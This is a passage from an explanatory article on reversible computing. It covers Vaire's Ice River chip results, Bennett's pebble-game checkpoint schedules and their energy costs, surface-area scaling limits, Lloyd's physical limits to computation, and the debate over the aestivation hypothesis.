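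Frank was part of the MIT group that built prototype reversible processors later in the decade. According to Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*, extra components and longer wiring offset some of the MIT chips' energy savings. There was also little commercial reason to continue, since the energy an ordinary chip needed for a given computation was halving every 1.6 years. Other groups measured substantial savings. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites an adiabatic design that used about a fifth of the usual energy in a 0.13-micrometre process.

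In 2020 Frank, by then at Sandia National Laboratories, and colleagues published a design that they believe is the first to avoid both sudden losses and floating wires. In their design, a transistor must never switch on while there is a voltage across it (a "spark") or switch off while current is flowing through it (a "squelch"). The power clock must rise and fall gradually and stay level in between, so that transistors can switch safely during the pauses.

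The design needs eight power clocks and four wires for each bit. A clock cycle lasts eight ramp times, so the design would run at 125 MHz with 1-nanosecond ramps. Frank and colleagues predicted that, with a manufacturing process designed to minimize leakage, the design could be more energy-efficient than any other known semiconductor logic.

### Is reversible computing the only long-term route?

Frank has long argued that general digital computing will eventually have to become reversible. An ordinary gate destroys the old value of its output each time it operates, and so wastes at least the energy used to represent a bit. Engineers can reduce that energy, but noise and leakage will eventually limit how far, and Landauer's bound sets a final limit. Once the energy can't be reduced further, irreversible computers can't increase their number of operations per joule at a given temperature, whatever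 devices they use. Frank and Xie therefore called reversible computing "the only physically possible alternative." Rodolfo Rosini, chief executive of Vaire Computing, the London start-up where Frank now works, makes a similar claim in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Cool Runnings*, where he describes reversible computing as the only viable path for conventional computing markets.

Frank and Xie expected the smallest transistors to reach Landauer's bound around 2035 if trends continued. That date now looks much too early. Thornton puts today's switching energy at about a million times the bound, though that figure is not directly comparable with a forecast for the smallest transistors. Frank and Xie also projected that reversible computers would be 1,000 to 100,000 times more cost-effective than ordinary ones by the 2050s.

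The projection also assumed that leakage would fall to one kT per device per millisecond, over 200 million times less than the nanowatt in the example above. Frank and Xie knew of no physical law against this, but they acknowledged that the advantage would disappear if leakage did not improve. They argued convincingly that irreversible computing has a limit, but they did not show that engineers can build reversible machines that surpass it. Frank and colleagues wrote in 2020 that getting the most from reversible computing would probably require new kinds of devices.

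The record so far gives some reason for doubt. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything large enough to sell. DeBenedictis describes a loop in which critics list the same problems, funders accept them as risks, and the next team reaches the same milestone. The main obstacle in this account is energy loss in the power supply's inductors, which Frank and Xie also identified.

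### Vaire's Ice River chip

Rosini founded Vaire in 2021 with Hannah Earley, a Cambridge researcher in unconventional computing, and Andrew Sloss, formerly of the chip designer Arm. Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, has reversible logic and a resonator that acts as the power clock. Frank said in Science News's *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that no earlier chip had combined the two. A foundry made Ice River in an established 22-nanometre CMOS process. Earley said in Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the team had concentrated on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers, which move data along a row of cells.

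Vaire tested the chip in August 2025 and presented results the following month in the AI Infra Summit talk *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025). The company does not appear to have published a paper with the full measurements. The most detailed figures come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes a report in the trade publication EE Times. The summary gives a data rate of 500 MHz and energy recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. It is not fully reliable, since it dates the announcement to March 2025, when Vaire was still waiting for the chips.

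Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor as the energy used to drive the logic in each cycle divided by the energy lost in that cycle. An ordinary circuit loses all of that energy, so its factor is 1. The fraction saved is 1 minus the inverse of the factor, or 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder. The adder's figure agrees with the saving of about 30% that Science News reported.

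The result seems to include the power clock's losses, since Quantum Zeitgeist describes the test as comparing the power lost by the resonator with that lost by a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. This makes the result more meaningful than the larger savings simulated for logic alone.

It is less clear what kind of adder Vaire used for comparison. Science News refers to a regular chip performing the same computation, but Quantum Zeitgeist's description suggests Vaire may have run the same reversible circuit on a supply that switches abruptly. A conventional adder would have fewer transistors to charge. If the reversible adder had 1.41 times as much capacitance to switch in each cycle as a conventional one, a recovery factor of 1.41 would save nothing. Earley told Clarke that the second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area as well as energy recovery,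 which suggests the first was not meant to beat an optimized conventional design.

The results also fell short of the 50% saving, a recovery factor of 2, that Vaire had announced in May 2025. Kahn reported that this figure came from a computer simulation of the resonator alone. The fairest comparison is with the capacitor array, which saved 44%. Adding real logic reduced the saving to 29%, a recovery factor of 1.41. For the wire in the earlier example, that factor would lower the loss from about 850,000 times Landauer's bound to about 600,000 times.

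DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, called the result exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

By late 2026, Vaire had shown that a small chip made by a standard process can recover a useful share of its energy with the power supply on board. It had not shown a complete processor or energy savings on a commercial workload. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described the company's hardware as a proof of concept. Vaire's website listed press coverage up to September but no newer chip results. The company told FirstPrinciples that it plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028.

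### Starting with quantum computers

DeBenedictis proposes a narrower first use, in chips that control quantum computers. Some of these chips operate at about 4 kelvin, close to the quantum bits, where heat is a serious problem. Sudden voltage changes in the controller can also disturb the quantum bits, and adiabatic circuits avoid such changes.

Low temperatures also make a better power supply possible. A reversible chip still moves about as much energy in and out of its logic as an ordinary one, so its inductors must store and release all of it every cycle. In the cold, designers can use superconducting inductors, which have very little resistance. One type, the kinetic inductor, stores energy mainly in the motion of charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. Kinetic inductors hold more energy in a given space than ordinary coils and can be placed closer together.

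DeBenedictis tested the idea by calculation on Horse Ridge, an existing 4-by-4-millimetre controller chip that gives off 10 to 165 milliwatts at 4 kelvin. A single layer of kinetic inductors covering the same area could handle an estimated 425 milliwatts at 1 GHz, well above the chip's maximum. By the same method, converting a high-end AI accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

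## What does reversibility cost in memory and time, and how far does it raise the ultimate limits?

Reversible computers need extra steps and storage, which a fair comparison with ordinary computers has to include. Bennett's 1973 method reduced the storage for the million-step example to about 63,000 squares by cutting the job into segments. In 1989 he published a schedule that needs far less storage but repeats much more of the work.

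### Checkpoints within checkpoints

Computer scientists usually describe this schedule as a game with pebbles on a row of numbered positions. Position 0 is the input, which is always available, and position 5 is the state of the computation after five segments. A pebble on a position means memory holds a checkpoint of that state. The player may place or remove a pebble only if the position just before it is occupied, because the machine needs the earlier state to compute or uncompute the later one. The game ends when the only pebble left is on the last position.

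With four segments, the player can place 1, place 2 and remove 1, then place 3, place 4 and remove 3. To clear position 2, the player places 1 again, removes 2 and then removes 1. This takes nine moves, with at most three pebbles on the row at once.

Bennett's schedule applies the same pattern at every scale. The machine computes to the midpoint, continues to the end, and then removes the midpoint by running the first half backward. Doubling the number of segments therefore triples the number of moves but adds only one checkpoint. For 1,024 (2¹⁰) segments, the schedule takes 59,049 (3¹⁰) moves and 11 checkpoints.

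Dividing each stretch into more than two parts saves moves but uses more memory. With k parts at each of h levels, the schedule covers kʰ segments in (2k − 1)ʰ moves, using h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. Several choices of k and h cover 1,024 segments.

| Parts per level | Levels | Moves | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 59,049 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 32 | 2 | 3,969 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 2,047 | 1,024 |

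In the million-step example, each of the 1,024 segments is about 977 steps long. Eleven checkpoints and the history of one segment fill about 12,000 squares, compared with a million for the full history. But the machine takes about 231 million steps, not counting the time spent copying checkpoints. At 0.01kT per step, it dissipates 2.3 million kT, more than three times the 693,000kT that the ordinary machine must dissipate. To match the ordinary machine's minimum, it would have to run slowly enough to dissipate only 0.003kT per step.

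The slowdown gets worse as jobs get longer, because the number of moves grows as the 1.58th power of the number of segments. Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, calculated that a job that normally takes one minute on a processor running 100 million instructions a second would take about a year with this slowdown.

Better schedules can't remove the problem entirely. Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games*, proved that no other strategy in this game covers as many segments with so few checkpoints. Knill (1995), in *An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game*, showed how to find the schedule with the fewest moves for a given number of checkpoints. That schedule takes fewer moves than Bennett's but still requires a great deal of recomputation.

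A method that does not follow the rules of the game might do better. One known method needs essentially no extra memory but can take exponentially longer. According to Condon and colleagues, it was still unknown in October 2026 whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one in both time and memory, to within a constant factor. All known methods fall short of this in time, memory, or both.

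Frank and Ammer (2017), in *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes*, found evidence that reversible machines must sometimes use more time or memory than irreversible ones. They proved that when machines are given certain extra operations as black boxes, no reversible machine can match the irreversible ones in both time and memory. A method that avoids the loss would therefore have to exploit details of how ordinary machines work, which makes such a method unlikely but does not rule it out.

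### When erasing saves energy

Recomputation also uses energy, so a machine may use less in total if it erases some of its checkpoints. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, add erasure to the game. The player may erase any checkpoint except the final answer, whether or not the previous position is occupied. Every reversible move uses one fixed amount of energy and every erasure uses another, and the player tries to finish with the lowest total.

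If an erasure takes less energy than a reversible move, the machine should erase each old checkpoint as soon as it has computed the next. It then needs only two checkpoints at a time, and extra memory saves no energy. If an erasure takes more energy, the best schedule for a long job repeats a single pattern. The machine starts from one checkpoint, works reversibly through a block of segments, uncomputes everything between the first and last checkpoints, and erases the first. The last checkpoint then becomes the start of the next block.

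In the running example, erasing a checkpoint of 1,000 random bits dissipates at least 693kT. A reversible move takes about 3,900 steps and dissipates about 39kT at the same speed as before, so an erasure dissipates as much energy as about 18 moves. With 11 checkpoints, the best block is 10 segments long and takes 19 moves and one erasure.

| Schedule for 1,024 segments | Energy dissipated |
|---|---|
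| Bennett's schedule, no erasures | 2,300,000kT |
| Erase every checkpoint | 750,000kT |
| Blocks of 10 segments, one erasure per block | 147,000kT |

These figures apply if erasure dissipates no more than Landauer's bound, and they exclude the copying of checkpoints. Even so, the mixed schedule uses about a fifth of the energy that the ordinary machine must dissipate.

Avoiding erasure uses so much energy here because the machine is at the limit of its memory. Without erasing anything, S checkpoints can cover at most 2^(S−1) segments, which is exactly 1,024 for 11 checkpoints. At this limit, each extra checkpoint doubles the length of the job but nearly triples the number of moves, so the energy used per segment keeps rising. Erasing every checkpoint uses the same energy per segment however long the job is. Thumann and Soloveichik found that with eight checkpoints, if each erasure uses as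 much energy as five moves, the schedule with the fewest erasures can use more energy than erasing every checkpoint.

With a slower clock, reversible moves use less energy relative to erasures, so the best blocks become longer. They can grow to 2^(S−2) segments, because one checkpoint has to stay at the start of the block, which leaves only S − 1 to work with. As the clock slows without limit, the energy per segment falls toward the energy needed to erase one checkpoint divided by 2^(S−2). In the example this is 693kT divided by 512, or about 1.4kT.

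These results apply to programs treated as a single chain of complete states. A program designed to be reversible may need no checkpoints. Frank and Knight wrote a simulation of an electron's quantum wavefunction in their own reversible language, and reported that it ran at a constant speed without accumulating garbage. The physical laws it simulated were also reversible. For other kinds of problems, Frank and Knight did not know whether the extra work would cancel the benefits of reversible hardware.

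### Surface area and volume

If the extra work is manageable, reversible computers have an advantage that grows with their size, because heat can leave a computer only through its surface, while the number of devices inside can grow with its volume.

If cooling can remove at most F units of entropy per second through each unit of surface area, a computer with surface area A can remove at most FA per second. If each irreversible operation creates entropy s, the computer can sustain at most FA/s such operations per second. Beyond a certain thickness, adding more devices doesn't make it faster.

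In a slow reversible device, an operation that takes time t creates entropy b/t, where b depends on the technology. A computer of volume V with n devices per unit volume performs nV/t operations per second, so it creates entropy at a rate of nVb/t². It can remove entropy at a rate of at most FA, where A is its surface area and F is the maximum entropy flux per unit area. Equating the two rates gives the shortest sustainable operation time, t = √(nVb/(FA)). The total rate of operations is then √(nFAV/b), which is proportional to √(AV) when n, F and b are fixed.

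The speed of a spherical computer of radius R grows as R² if it is irreversible and as R^2.5 if it is reversible. If the radius increases a hundredfold, the irreversible computer becomes 10,000 times faster and the reversible one 100,000 times faster, although each device in the reversible computer runs at a tenth of its former speed.

The reversible computer outperforms the irreversible one only if V/A exceeds Fb/(ns²), so the size at which it overtakes depends heavily on the technology. In 1997, Frank and Knight estimated that a few hundred layers of reversible circuits made with existing technology could outperform any existing machine. Such circuits would have to fill an astronomically large machine to beat the best irreversible computer that physics allows. With hypothetical nanotechnology, they thought a few microns would be enough.

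Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) confirmed this scaling and proved that no computer above absolute zero, classical or quantum, can do better. A perfectly isolated machine could in principle use its whole volume at full speed, but a real one has to correct errors. Frequent checks can suppress errors in a quantum machine, because the chance of an error at first grows only with the square of the time since the last check. The checks use energy, and Earley found that the best balance between checking and computing again gives √(AV). If a machine cannot use this effect, errors occur at a steady rate, and the limit for frictionless computing falls to A. Earley's analysis suggests that molecular computers driven by random motion, like Bennett's Brownian computer, could still reach √(AV).

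At astronomical sizes, gravity changes the scaling. A computer avoids collapsing into a black hole only if its mass grows no faster than its radius R, so it must become less dense or take the form of a shell. A reversible computer's rate of computation then grows as R^1.5 and eventually only as R, the same as for an irreversible computer. Earley estimates that the two rates coincide at roughly the size of the visible universe.

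The advantage also depends on how compact the computer must be. Frank and Knight considered a simulation of a cube of cells, N on each side, in which every cell interacts with its neighbours. If the computer's width can grow only in proportion to N, reversible hardware is faster by a factor of about √N. If the processors can spread out to cool, the factor is only N^(1/12). With a million cells on each side, these factors are about 1,000 and 3, ignoring constants. Reversible hardware has no such scaling advantage for independent tasks, such as searching separate parts of a list, because the processors can be spread as far apart as necessary.

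Checkpointing can also cancel the gain. Bennett's schedule for 1,024 segments runs each segment about 58 times on average. Since the gain grows as √R, the computer's radius would have to be about 3,300 times larger to offset the extra runs.

### The limits for one kilogram

Even a computer that never erased anything would have a maximum speed, because quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change state. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) calculated this limit for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

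A system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move to a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If all the computer's mass were available as energy, E = mc² would be about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates slows each gate but leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged. The computer's memory depends on how many states its matter and energy can take, and Lloyd estimated it at about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Using all of it would require turning the computer into radiation at more than 500 million kelvin.

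Neither limit depends on Landauer's bound, but both assume almost perfect control. Lloyd calculated that the hot computer could radiate away about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits of entropy per second. If every operation erased a bit, it could perform only about that many operations per second, nearly ten billion times fewer than the quantum limit allows.

Reversible operations avoid that restriction, but errors still create entropy that the computer must remove. At full speed, it could tolerate less than one error per ten billion operations, and correcting even those would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly. He estimated a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for ordinary matter storing about one bit per atomic nucleus.

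### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's bound is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that this could explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations. An advanced civilization might gather resources and then lie dormant until it could use them more efficiently. They called this aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals.

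The microwave radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, its temperature will fall until, in about 1.4 trillion years, it reaches a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin set by the accelerating expansion. A joule will then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is today. The mass-energy of the Earth alone could then power more erasures than that of the whole observable universe could today.

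Sandberg and colleagues argued that even a civilization using reversible computing would have to erase bits to correct errors and create blank memory, so it would still benefit from waiting. They also accounted for the civilization's own heat. The faster it uses its energy, the warmer it gets, so cutting its power 10,000-fold gives ten times as many erasures in total.

For a civilization that controls a supercluster of galaxies, they estimated 10⁸⁰ erasures if it has to finish before protons decay, in about 10³³ years. A machine running at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which they considered more realistic, could perform 10⁹³ erasures. At the lowest possible temperature the total is 10¹¹⁵, but the machine would have to pause for 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to let the heat escape.

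In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel dispute the reason for waiting. They argue that the resource a civilization uses up is negentropy, not energy. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, and one bit of it can erase one bit of data at any temperature.

Suppose a civilization has a hot object and a cold one. An ideal engine running between them can power erasures and put the resulting entropy into the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends only on how much entropy the objects can absorb, so the temperature of space makes no difference. Today's universe is full of matter that is out of equilibrium and could serve the same purpose. Bennett and colleagues say the original argument depends on the unstated assumption that all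 the entropy has to go into the background radiation.

Waiting helps only after a civilization controls all reachable matter well enough to prevent any wasteful interactions, and has used up every difference within that matter. It can then exploit only the temperature difference between its warm matter and the cooling sky. Sandberg and colleagues said that from then on, the number of erasures it can perform is inversely proportional to the final temperature of space.

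According to the reply, the large future totals are still possible, but there is no reason to stay dormant now. A civilization can compute today without reducing what it can do later, as long as it keeps its waste entropy in matter it controls. It also has good reason to take over more matter quickly, which makes the absence of visible aliens harder to explain. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model leaves out much of real cosmology, and that even the late benefit of waiting might disappear in a fuller treatment.

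They also point out that a reversible civilization produces entropy from speed as well as from errors. If errors add entropy at a steady rate e per device, an operation lasting time t produces b/t + et in total, where b/t is the part due to speed. This total is lowest, at 2√(be), when t = √(b/e). Slowing down further would waste negentropy, much as leakage makes a chip less efficient if it runs too slowly.

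Estimates of future computation therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on irreversible operations. The surface-area limit applies only to computers that create at least a fixed amount of entropy per operation. Lloyd's figures for one kilogram start from energy and entropy and do not assume erasure. The same is true of his later estimate for the whole universe, in *Computational capacity of the universe*. The totals given by Sandberg and colleagues count erasures, so they equal the number of operations only if each operation erases one bit. A reversible machine that made one error per million one-bit operations, and had to erase only the record of its errors, could perform about 5 × 10⁹⁷ operations with 10⁹³ erasures.
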